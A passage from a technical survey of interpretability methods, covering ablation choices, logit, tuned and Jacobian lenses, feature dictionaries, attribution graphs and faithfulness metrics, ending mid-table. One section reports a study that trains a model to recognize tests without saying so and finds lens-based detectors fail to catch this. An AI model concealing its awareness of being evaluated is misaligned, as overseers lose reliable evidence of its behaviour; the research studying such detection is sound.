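The main findings held. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks mattered to their tasks but were barely specific to them, while neuron circuits were much more specific. The choice of replacement couldn't affect the finding that heads and MLP blocks recur across examples far more than neurons do, because that finding doesn't involve ablation. Some individual results changed more than the averages. In two Llama models, the necessity of RelP's neuron circuits fell from just under 0.5 to between 0.36 and 0.39. Neuron circuits for addition became more specific in several models.

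Switching from zero to mean ablation produced shifts but no reversals. Switching from EAP-IG to RelP mattered much more, reducing the necessity of head-and-MLP circuits from 0.56 to 0.11. However, Li and Subramani found the circuits by the same procedure as before and changed the ablation only when testing them. They also didn't try resampling or optimal constants. Their conclusions are broad comparisons across many models and tasks, which small changes are less likely to overturn than a claim about one head.

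### Does the ablation define the task, or are some ablations worse?

Miller and colleagues favor the view that different ablations define different tasks. They recommend zero ablation for finding an indirect object circuit that includes whatever makes the model output a name at all. They recommend mean ablation for explaining how the model picks the right name, given that a name comes next. X-Proportion strongly supports this view. The model does use token positions, and whether finding them is part of the task depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

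Other results are hard to defend as answers to a different question. Noise made a helpful head look harmful, and zero ablation raised the score of an answer that the ablated head supported. Researchers don't choose these methods to learn how a model reacts to activations it never produces, so it is more accurate to say that the ablation measured the wrong thing, as Li and Janson, and also Zhang and Nanda, argue.

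The two views are compatible if the analyst separates what an ablation removes from how much else it disturbs. The analyst defines the question by choosing whether to remove everything, only what varies between inputs, or only the identity of a name. Among replacements that remove the same information, one that causes fewer contradictions is better. Optimal ablation is a strong candidate for measuring how much a component's information about the input matters, but it can't show whether the model needs something constant from the component, because the replacement constant may supply it. For example, an optimal constant for X-Proportion could restore the token positions and make the disputed edge look useless.

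When zero ablation breaks a model, the cause may be the loss of a constant that the model needs or a reaction to an abnormal activation. Replacing the component's output with its average over ordinary text can help separate these causes, because that average is closer to normal activations but doesn't preserve what is constant only within the task. Suppose the component that outputs 4 or 6 on the task averages 1 on ordinary text, and replacing its output with 1 makes the model fail. The component then supplies something that the task in particular requires. If it instead averages 5 on ordinary text, the model still succeeds after the replacement, and the failure under zero ablation shows only that the next unit depends on a value that is nearly always present.

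## Training a lens or a feature dictionary

Researchers often use a lens to find out what a model has computed by a given layer. The lens turns the residual stream at that layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "Paris" has the highest score at layer 20, researchers may conclude that the model had computed the answer by then. Whether "Paris" scores highest can depend on how they built the lens.

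### Three lenses

A transformer's last step normalizes the residual stream and multiplies it by a fixed unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. If h_L is the residual stream after the last layer, the logits are W_U norm(h_L).

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to the stream at an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(h_ℓ)

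This amounts to zero ablation of all the later layers at once. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out, it has the same weakness, since the last step may depend on the average of what those layers add. Layers can also represent the same information in different coordinates. Their tuned lens corrects for both problems:

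tuned lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The constant b_ℓ stands in for what the later layers would have added, much like the constant in optimal ablation, and the matrix A_ℓ translates the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues train a separate A_ℓ and b_ℓ for each layer to make the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final predictions. They start from the logit lens (A_ℓ leaves the state unchanged and b_ℓ is zero) and train for 250 steps on about 66 million tokens in total.

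The Jacobian lens comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses an average of slopes. For each prompt in a corpus, the researchers compute how a slight change in each number of the stream at token t would change each number of the final stream, both at t and at every later token t′. They then average the resulting tables of slopes, called Jacobians, over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

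J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

This lens, which is not trained to predict anything, gives a token a high score if the state would, in an average context, make the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

A model whose residual stream holds a single number, h, shows how the three differ. Suppose the later layers turn h into h², which is the final score of token A. If h is currently 3, A's final score is 9. The example omits normalization, and its tuned lens is the straight line that best predicts h² from h across the corpus, by least squares.

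| States in the corpus | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 8.67 | 12 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 5.67 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 3 | 11 | 12 |

If token B has a score of 7 that the later layers do not change, A scores higher than B in the model's final output. For the same state, the logit lens puts B ahead with all three corpora, while the other two lenses put A ahead with the first and third corpora and B ahead with the second.

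The logit lens is the order-0 case of the jet expansions that Chen and colleagues proposed. Call the last step υ, so that υ(h) = W_U norm(h). Expanding υ around the intermediate state h_ℓ and evaluating the expansion at the final state h_L gives

υ(h_L) = υ(h_ℓ) + Dυ(h_ℓ)(h_L − h_ℓ) + higher-order terms

where Dυ is the slope of υ. Order 0 keeps only υ(h_ℓ). A higher order isn't necessarily better for a lens, because the first-order term contains h_L − h_ℓ, which is everything the later layers add. If the last step were exactly linear, a first-order lens would show the model's final answer at every layer, including layers where the model had not yet worked it out.

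### What each lens leaves open

| Setting | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The last step, with or without the last layer before it | The model's final predictions | The last or second-to-last stream, at the same token, later tokens or both |
| Corpus | None | Usually held-out pretraining text | Usually text that resembles pretraining data |
| Fitting | None | Loss, steps, learning rate, weight decay | Mean or median, which tokens to skip, whether attention may change |

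For all three, the analyst must also choose whether to normalize the intermediate state by its own size or by the size of the final state. This choice scales every logit by the same factor, which changes the probabilities but not which token ranks first. With two tokens, logits of 2 and 1 give the first token 73%, while logits of 4 and 2 give it 88%. A claim about how confident the model was at layer 20 therefore depends on the normalization.

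The analyst then has to turn thousands of token scores into a finding. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures whether a model internally treats a statement as false. It fits a Jacobian lens to layers 8 to 32 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B using 24 short texts. At each layer it counts how many of the top ten tokens are on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words for falsity, then averages the counts over layers 16 to 28. The list includes "confused" and "misunderstanding", which might also rank highly when a question is merely unclear. Many other choices of texts, layers, cutoff and words would also be defensible.

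### Final predictions or intermediate steps

The first argument for training a lens was that the logit lens fails on some models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave plausible ones. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, both from 2022, the logit lens's top token was often the input token. The logit lens was also consistently biased toward some tokens. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the smallest and largest models they compared from the Pythia family differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens greatly reduced this bias.

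Someone using only the logit lens might therefore have concluded that GPT-Neo doesn't form a prediction until its late layers, while someone using the tuned lens might have concluded that it forms one early. The tuned lens better measures how well a layer's state predicts the output. But it is trained to make that prediction, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it shows what the model is computing at that layer.

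Gurnee and colleagues applied three lenses to a prompt that requires Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before it can give the color red. With the Jacobian lens, the top tokens go from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as the layers progress. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but only meaningless fragments before about 58% of the way through the model. The tuned lens shows "red" as the top token from 38% onward, and "Mars" appears only at lower ranks in some layers. An analyst using the tuned lens could easily report that the model recalls the answer directly, while the other two lenses support the conclusion that it identifies the planet first.

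Gurnee and colleagues then tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, such as the result of the first operation in a sum. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts highest on every set, and the tuned lens ranked them lowest overall. On two sets the tuned lens found almost none, probably because the next token at the position tested was a period or a line break. The order reversed when they scored the lenses by how well they predicted the model's next token, with the tuned lens best and the Jacobian lens worst.

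CODI, a small model that does arithmetic in six hidden vectors instead of written steps, gives a similar but weaker example. In a 2026 test on one word problem, the logit lens showed the intermediate values 8 and 16 but never 10, which the tester took to be the final answer. A tuned lens trained on 500 school math problems did show 10. However, 10 is wrong, since 8 and 16 are correct steps toward the actual answer, 24. The tuned lens may have shown a mistake that later appeared in the output. The result also depended on the training data, because 10 appeared when the tester trained a lens on hidden vectors 1, 3 and 5 but not when they used only 3 and 5.

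### The language of the fitting text

Researchers have used lenses to test whether multilingual models work in English internally. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens and found an English-like stage in the middle of Llama 2 models, before the output language appeared. They preferred it to the tuned lens because a lens trained to match the final output could hide an English stage. The evidence on "Mars" and "red" suggests this concern was justified. Gurnee and colleagues later got English tokens from the Jacobian lens on a Chinese prompt and drew a similar conclusion.

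He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, showed that such a result can come from the text used to fit the lens. They fitted each Jacobian lens on 100 texts in a single language, then applied the lenses to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the lens fitted on English text gave "London" and the lens fitted on Chinese text gave the Chinese word for London. The table shows how often two lenses gave different top tokens, as a range over four layers. A ridge lens is a linear map fitted by regression, related to the tuned lens.

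| Model | Lenses compared | Prompts with different top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | Jacobian, English and Chinese text | 64–100% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Jacobian, two sets of English text | 1–8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Jacobian, two sets of Chinese text | 2–10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Jacobian, English and Chinese text | 51–80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Jacobian, English and German text | 29–80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Jacobian and ridge, both on English text | 49–92% |

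On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, most of the top tokens across layers were in Latin script with the English lens and in Chinese script with the Chinese lens. For those prompts, an analyst could reverse the conclusion about whether the model works in English or in Chinese by changing the text used to fit the lens, and either choice is easy to defend. These reversals became less common when the team used 300 texts per lens, although the rate at which the top tokens differed barely changed. Numbers and proper names whose expected token is the same in both languages showed no such split.

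The logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so this objection doesn't apply to the work of Wendler and colleagues. But the logit lens can still be biased, as Belrose and colleagues found on GPT-Neo. If a similar bias favored English tokens in another model, it could look just like an English stage. The safer conclusion, which both lenses from He and colleagues support, is that the state at that layer contains information about London.

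### The layer a lens aims at

The target chosen for a Jacobian lens can determine whether the lens appears to find meaningful content. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which passes its stream through the same 48 layers four times. Wang and Reid first used the usual target, the final state, and got only punctuation for the first three loops. When they targeted the end of each loop with a separate lens, meaningful content appeared from the second loop onward.

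Their explanation is that Ouro's training makes the state at the end of every loop directly readable as tokens. Each loop converts its results into that form and the next loop converts them back, which an average linear map cannot capture. They tested this with the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", tracking the concept of Italy. An ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B, carried the concept across 39 layers in a form the lens could still detect. In Ouro, the lens stopped detecting it between the second loop and the third, even though both loops contained it.

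The usual summary statistics would have suggested the opposite. The states that the lens predicted for Ouro's next loop had a cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.45 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for Qwen. Wang and Reid therefore judge whether a lens works at long range by two tests instead of overall similarity: a known concept must rank well above chance, and changing the state along the lens's direction for that concept must change the model's behavior. By these tests, the punctuation came from the lens rather than from empty loops.

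### Does a trained lens add its own computation?

A lens with enough freedom could solve the task itself. An affine map like the tuned lens can't do much computation, but it can exploit correlations. In the earlier example of two coins that always match, a model that outputs x₁ never uses x₂, yet x₂ predicts its output perfectly. A lens trained to match the output could therefore use x₂ just as well as x₁. The Jacobian lens uses an average slope, which would give x₂ no weight because changing x₂ alone never changes the output. In this respect, the tuned lens resembles the conditional Shapley value, and the Jacobian lens resembles the interventional one.

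Belrose and colleagues limited the risk in two ways. They trained the lens on the model's own predictions instead of the correct next tokens, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model's predictions don't reflect. They also kept the model's unembedding matrix. To test the lens causally, they searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affect the tuned lens's output, then ablated them in the model. Ablating these directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely mainly on incidental correlations, though a direction can affect both outputs for different reasons.

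Gurnee and colleagues found a problem that this test could miss. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the linear part of their tuned lens left the state almost unchanged, and removing the constant b_ℓ made the tuned lens's readings nearly identical to the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage in those layers therefore came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input, so that advantage can't be evidence about what the model computed for a particular prompt.

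They also compared the three lenses by intervening on the model. Each lens assigns every token a direction in the residual stream. On the prompts that needed two steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. In three sizes of model, swapping one intermediate concept for another also changed the answer to match the new concept much more often with the Jacobian lens than with the other two.

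This test partly favors the Jacobian lens when the model names the concept itself, because the lens's directions are by definition those that change the output. For example, Sonnet 4.5 chose soccer when asked to think of a sport, and after the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, it answered "Rugby". But the definition doesn't guarantee the result for intermediate concepts. The "Mars" direction is defined as the one that makes the model more likely to say "Mars", which doesn't require it to control whether the model says "red".

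A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. In one experiment, Wang and Reid found no causal effect when they ablated a single direction, but the effect appeared when they ablated ten. The number of directions ablated is a free parameter of the causal test, as is the replacement value.

### What an average slope leaves out

Two theories of the Jacobian lens disagree about what it measures. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average slope equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the final state:

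E[J(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) × Cov(h)⁻¹

Here f(h) is the average final state that follows from h. In the one-number model, both slopes are 4 for the symmetric corpus 1, 2, 3. For the lopsided corpus 1, 1, 4, the average slope is still 4, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 5. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, because a few of their numbers are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues accept that this creates a bias, which they found shrinks as the layer gets closer to the target. The two groups mainly disagree about whether the Gaussian case is a useful starting point.

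Ostrow and colleagues instead split the lens's response to a direction v into three factors:

size of response = ρ_c(v) × ρ_τ(v) × a(v)

The factor a(v) is the average size of the effect on the final state. The factors ρ_τ and ρ_c lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later tokens and across contexts, respectively. Suppose a direction raises the score of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. It affects the output every time, but these effects average to zero, so the lens never shows it. A concept's absence from the Jacobian lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

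Both theories lead to new versions of the lens. Yan and colleagues average only over the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest slopes, which made the lens better at finding correct intermediate concepts. Ostrow and colleagues weight the later tokens by a wave of adjustable frequency, so that the lens can detect effects that alternate from token to token. The usual lens corresponds to a frequency of zero. Both changes are reasonable improvements, but each adds a setting that the analyst has to choose.

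### Choices that mattered little, and some that didn't

Several choices had little effect. Gurnee and colleagues compared five ways of computing the slopes on Sonnet 4.5, each with a mean and a median, and got fairly consistent results for both identifying intermediate concepts and causal effects. The Jacobian lens beat the other two with as few as 10 prompts. Dropping the first few tokens of each passage, or tokens just before punctuation, didn't help noticeably.

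This is compatible with He and colleagues' finding that language has a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues varied the amount and selection of text within a broad mixture, and scored the lens by whether a known concept appeared anywhere near the top. He and colleagues changed the language and looked only at the top token. When they refit the lens on fresh text in the same language, few top tokens changed. Together, the results suggest that refitting on a new sample of similar text changes a lens's readings slightly, while refitting on a different kind of text can reverse them.

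Work on images has found similar stability under resampling. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, use the slopes of an image-processing network to estimate how different two pictures look to people. When they refitted their lens with new image crops, they recovered nearly the same set of directions, with an overlap of 0.962 out of 1. The choice of layer mattered more. On one standard dataset, their estimates had a correlation of 0.850 with human ratings when they fitted the lens after the first block, but no higher than 0.780 from the third block onward.

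The choice of layers can have a much larger effect in language models. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to rank 16 models by how stable their internal representation of a fact is when someone rewords the question. One score measures how far each fact's representation moves, and the other measures whether the representations keep the same distances from one another. The main ranking uses the last quarter of the layers. The table gives the rank correlation between that ranking and the rankings from other choices of layers.

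| Representation used | Movement of each fact | Distances between facts |
|---|---|---|
| Layers at 40–60% of depth | 0.14 | −0.10 |
| Layers at 60–80% of depth | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Layers at 80–100% of depth | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Last layer only | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Last quarter, without the lens | 0.47 | 0.89 |

The high agreement in the third row is expected because those layers make up most of the last quarter. The ranking from the middle layers is essentially unrelated to the published one, so anyone claiming that one model's knowledge is more stable than another's needs to say which layers they used.

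Shi and colleagues have a good reason to use late layers, and it doesn't depend on which models come out ahead. They copied the state from the original question into the reworded one and checked whether the model then gave the original answer. In the last quarter of the layers this worked 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the state came from a question about a different fact. At 40% to 50% of depth the rates were 38% and 36%, so the states there carried almost nothing specific to the fact.

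Word lists are harder to justify independently. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when a model recognizes that someone is testing it but doesn't mention this in its reasoning. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognized a test, which gave them a label to check against. They built 22 scores from the Jacobian lens, using different lists of words about evaluation and deployment, and computed each score at 11 points in the text. Some scores subtracted the result for unrelated control words, and others took the difference between two lists.

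No method Donnelly and colleagues tried, including simple trained classifiers, detected recognition reliably. A less careful team could have reported only the best of the 242 combinations of score and position, which might have looked impressive on a single dataset. Donnelly and colleagues also fixed the layer range in advance from earlier work, so they couldn't tune it to the labels. Their negative result applies to the detectors they built, and a better word list might still work.

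The choice of word list also depends on the language of the text used to fit the lens. A lens fitted on Chinese text may show the Chinese word for "false" where a lens fitted on English text shows "false". With an English-only list, the first lens would seem to show that the model never detected the falsehood. The bilingual list in the study of false statements avoids this error, but it requires deciding which Chinese words are equivalent to the English ones.

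### Dictionaries of features

A token is often the wrong unit for describing a state. "Bug" can mean an insect or a software fault, and the two meanings share one row of the unembedding matrix. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each vector as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

Here μ is an average, each d is a feature's direction, and each z measures how strongly the feature is present. Most z values are zero. The analyst chooses the dictionary size D and how many features each vector may use. A random seed determines where training starts.

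The size of a feature dictionary can change which features get credit for a model's output. For example, if a model gives red objects 2 points and squares 1 point, a red square scores 3. With a small dictionary that has the features "red" and "square", the attribution is 2 for "red" and 1 for "square". A larger dictionary also includes "red square", which describes the object with one feature instead of two. That feature gets all 3 points, and "red" gets none. Completeness holds in both cases, but "the red feature raised the score" is true only with the small dictionary.

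Leask and colleagues reported this kind of splitting in real dictionaries in 2025. When they trained a second autoencoder on the features of a first one, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that sparse autoencoders don't find a single correct set of units. The features also depend on the random seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features each on the same data from Llama 3 8B, using different seeds, and found that the dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features.

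He and colleagues got a more encouraging result with dictionaries they trained on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on hidden states. They use the features to explain why one token scores higher than another. For example, after a sentence about a programmer reproducing a crash, "bug" scored 20.37 logits higher than "insect". Features, many of them related to software faults, contributed 20.43 logits to this difference, leaving a remainder of −0.06.

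They then trained three dictionaries with different seeds at each of two sizes. For pairs like "bug" and "insect", each dictionary produced a group of related tokens. A third dictionary found 72% to 75% of the tokens on which the other two agreed, while a simple search for neighboring rows found 43% to 49%. This comparison somewhat overstates the stability because it ignores tokens that only one of the first two dictionaries found. Matching one feature with up to three features from another dictionary typically recovered 83% to 90% of its top tokens. The dictionaries shared much of their content but divided it differently among features. He and colleagues warn that two dictionaries can reproduce a score equally well but credit different features.

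A dictionary can still help when lenses disagree. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both top tokens on 75% of them. In the London example, one feature dominated the scores of both the English and the Chinese word. The comparison uses the same dictionary for both lenses, so it doesn't require the dictionary's features to be the only correct ones.

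A dictionary's seed and size also affect attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025 to trace how a language model arrives at an answer. To build a graph, they replace the model's MLP blocks with a dictionary trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs. Each active feature becomes a node, and each connection shows how much one feature directly contributes to another. The full graph is too large to read, so they keep only enough of the most influential nodes to account for a chosen share of the total influence.

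Suppose five features account for 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the total influence. A threshold of 80% keeps the first three, and a threshold of 90% keeps the first four. If the fourth feature represents the model's suspicion that it is being tested, that feature appears in the graph at the 90% threshold but not at 80%.

The size of the dictionary can change the result even with the threshold fixed at 80%. If a larger dictionary splits the third feature into three narrower ones with an influence of 5 each, the ranking becomes 40, 25, 12, 8, 5, 5, 5. The threshold now keeps the first four features and removes all three parts of the concept that had an influence of 15, although that concept has more influence than two of the features that remain. Merging related features after pruning can't bring it back, so an analyst who wants to claim that a concept played no part has to add up the influence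 of its features before applying the threshold.

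## Choosing the metric and the data that judge an attribution

An analyst who can't justify a baseline, propagation rule or lens in advance often tries several and keeps the one that scores best on faithfulness, or how closely the explanation matches what the model does. Most faithfulness tests involve changing the input and measuring how the output changes. The analyst has to choose how to change the input, and that choice can determine which option scores best.

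### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two most popular tests for image attributions. The deletion test replaces features with a baseline value, starting with the feature that has the highest attribution. The insertion test starts with every feature at the baseline and restores them in the same order. For a model f and an input x with d features, the scores are

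deletion = Σᵢ f(x with the top i features replaced)

insertion = Σᵢ f(x with all but the top i features replaced)

where i runs from 1 to d. A good explanation should have a low deletion score, because removing what matters makes the output fall early, and a high insertion score.

Take the linear model f = x₁ + 2x₂ at the input (3, 1), where the output is 5.

| Replacement values | Drop from replacing x₁ | Drop from replacing x₂ | Deletion score, x₁ first | Deletion score, x₂ first |
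|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Deleting features toward (0, 0) ranks x₁ above x₂, and deleting toward (2, 0) reverses the order. Integrated gradients gives credits of (3, 2) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (1, 2) from (2, 0), so each version scores better on the deletion test that uses its own baseline. The same happens in every linear model, because the drop in output and the credit both equal the weight times the feature's distance from the baseline. An analyst therefore can't use a deletion test toward zero to check whether zero was the right baseline.

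Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacements for their two tests. For insertion they started from a blurred image, partly because patches on a plain canvas can create false evidence (an oval patch may look like a balloon) and partly because blurring gave every method a higher score. For deletion they used a constant color, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but they don't determine a single replacement.

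According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that pick out a few regions sharply score better on deletion, while maps that spread some credit to secondary regions score better on insertion. RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed alongside the two tests, did best on insertion, and the 2022 paper's own method did best on deletion.

### Eleven baselines for the same explanations

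Picard, Boissin and colleagues studied how the baseline affects both tests in *Back to the Baseline* (2024). They proved that in a linear model, deletion toward zero favors gradient×input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time and records the drop in the model's output. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best if the test instead adds uniform noise to the features.

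The proof for noise has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 adds ½ on average, so in the example it raises the output by ½ for x₁ and by 1 for x₂. The reverse of the gradient's ranking therefore gets the lowest deletion score. The gradient's own ranking would get the lowest score if the test subtracted the noise. The broader point still holds, because the best ranking depends only on the weights with noise, but also on the feature values with zeros.

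Picard and colleagues scored 14,000 explanations of the image classifier ResNet50 with 11 baselines, including single colors, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The deletion ranking of methods changed greatly with the baseline. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, as measured by the network's internal features. Most of the deletion score came from images close to real ones. Insertion starts from the baseline alone, so methods score well mostly by quickly restoring something the network recognizes. The stability of the insertion ranking is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is right. On a vision transformer, the insertion ranking became somewhat unstable too.

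They argue that a good baseline should remove information without producing images that are unfamiliar to the network. None of the 11 baselines did both, and ResNet50 confidently assigned most of the baseline images to some class. Filling the gaps with a generative model can put the deleted evidence back. For example, if a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, the generator replaces deleted snow with more snow.

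One remedy is to generate a baseline image for each network that makes its last hidden layer output all zeros. This image removed information more effectively than the usual baselines while staying closer to the training distribution. That makes it easier to defend than black or gray, but the evidence does not show that the resulting attributions match ones known to be correct.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

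Tests for text usually remove a group of words at once. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, takes the words with the highest attributions as the explanation r. If m is the model's confidence in its original answer, the two scores are

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model needed the words for its prediction, and low sufficiency means that the words alone were enough. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. The analyst also has to choose how many words to include in r. *ERASER* either uses the average length of the passages that people highlighted in the same dataset, or averages each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

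Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank attribution methods differently. On movie reviews, explanations from gradients had better comprehensiveness than those from attention weights (0.142 against 0.129) but worse sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097, where lower is better). On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, randomly chosen words had better sufficiency (0.005) than attention (0.022) or gradients (0.031). The benchmark paper didn't claim that these were the best possible metrics.

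Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised both scores without improving any explanation. They trained a detector to recognize whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words, or was missing them. A wrapper sent complete texts to the original model, so its predictions and explanations stayed the same. The wrapper set the confidence in the original answer to 0 when the highlighted words were missing and to 1 when only those words were present.

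On movie reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, while LIME, the best of the real methods, scored 0.38 without the wrapper. Someone would have to add such a wrapper deliberately, but it shows that two models can agree on every complete text and still get very different scores. F and G in the coin example similarly agree on every input that occurs and differ elsewhere.

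Another benchmark, EVAL-X, is designed to avoid this by scoring explanations with a separate model that has seen texts with random words missing. Hsia and colleagues obtained optimal scores on it too with explanations that only encoded the predicted label. For example, an explanation can encode the label by highlighting a period for each positive review and a comma for each negative one.

### Infidelity

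Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses the size of the attributions as well as their order:

infidelity(φ) = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change to the input and φ is the attribution per unit of each input, so the attribution predicts that the output will drop by I·φ. The actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I). In the linear example, φ = (1, 2) predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is zero for any choice of I.

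In a nonlinear model, the choice of I matters. The shop's revenue model multiplies price by units sold, and its output at (3, 1) is 3.

| Explanation | Credit (price, units) | Infidelity, one input set to zero at a time | Infidelity, both set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (3, 3) | 0 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 0 |
| All credit to price | (3, 0) | 4.5 | 0 |

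Occlusion gets a perfect score if the test removes one input at a time and the worst score if it removes both. Removing both inputs checks only completeness, so it can't distinguish integrated gradients from an explanation that gives units no credit at all.

Yeh and colleagues proved that the optimal attribution method depends on the perturbations, I, used to judge it. The gradient is optimal when I makes very small changes to single inputs, and Shapley values are optimal when I changes random groups of inputs chosen with suitable probabilities. They reasonably regard this as a way to unify the methods, but it also means that an analyst's choice of I largely determines which method scores best. Sarpong and Commey add that several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with one another in a study by Tomsett and colleagues, so reporting a single metric can hide the fact that another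 would reverse the ranking.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average color in both the training and test images, then trains a network from scratch.

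ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of normal test photographs correctly. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, the original network got 0.5% right, but a network retrained on such images got 63.53%. About five sixths of the accuracy lost without retraining therefore came from the original network never having learned to handle these images.

Under ROAR, three basic methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that average noisy estimates, VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients first, did far better, but ordinary SmoothGrad did not. Squaring alone moved the basic methods from slightly below random to slightly above it, so whether to use signed or squared values is another free parameter.

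Retraining brings its own assumptions, because the network being tested is not the one that produced the attributions. If two inputs carry the same information, as the matching coins do, a new network can use the second coin instead of the first and lose no accuracy. The test would then suggest that the first coin didn't matter, even if the original network used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing features in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy is gone. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, also reports that Rong and colleagues found inconsistent rankings of methods depending on whether the most or least relevant pixels were removed first.

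The shape of the removed area can affect a ROAR score more than what the explanation reveals about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each bird photograph without using any model to choose the pixels. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' advantage may come from the shape of the removed area. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores.

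### How much circuits vary with the data

Scores for circuits depend on similar choices, including the order in which researchers average over sentences. The circuit also depends on which sentences they use to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, much like an average from a survey.

The effect of a single edge in GPT-2 small varied between inputs. Its standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with edge attribution patching, the faster gradient approximation. Subsequent circuit searches in the same study used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and covered three tasks, which were identifying indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, and choosing a year later than a given one.

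In the table, overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuit error is the fraction of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| What changed | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
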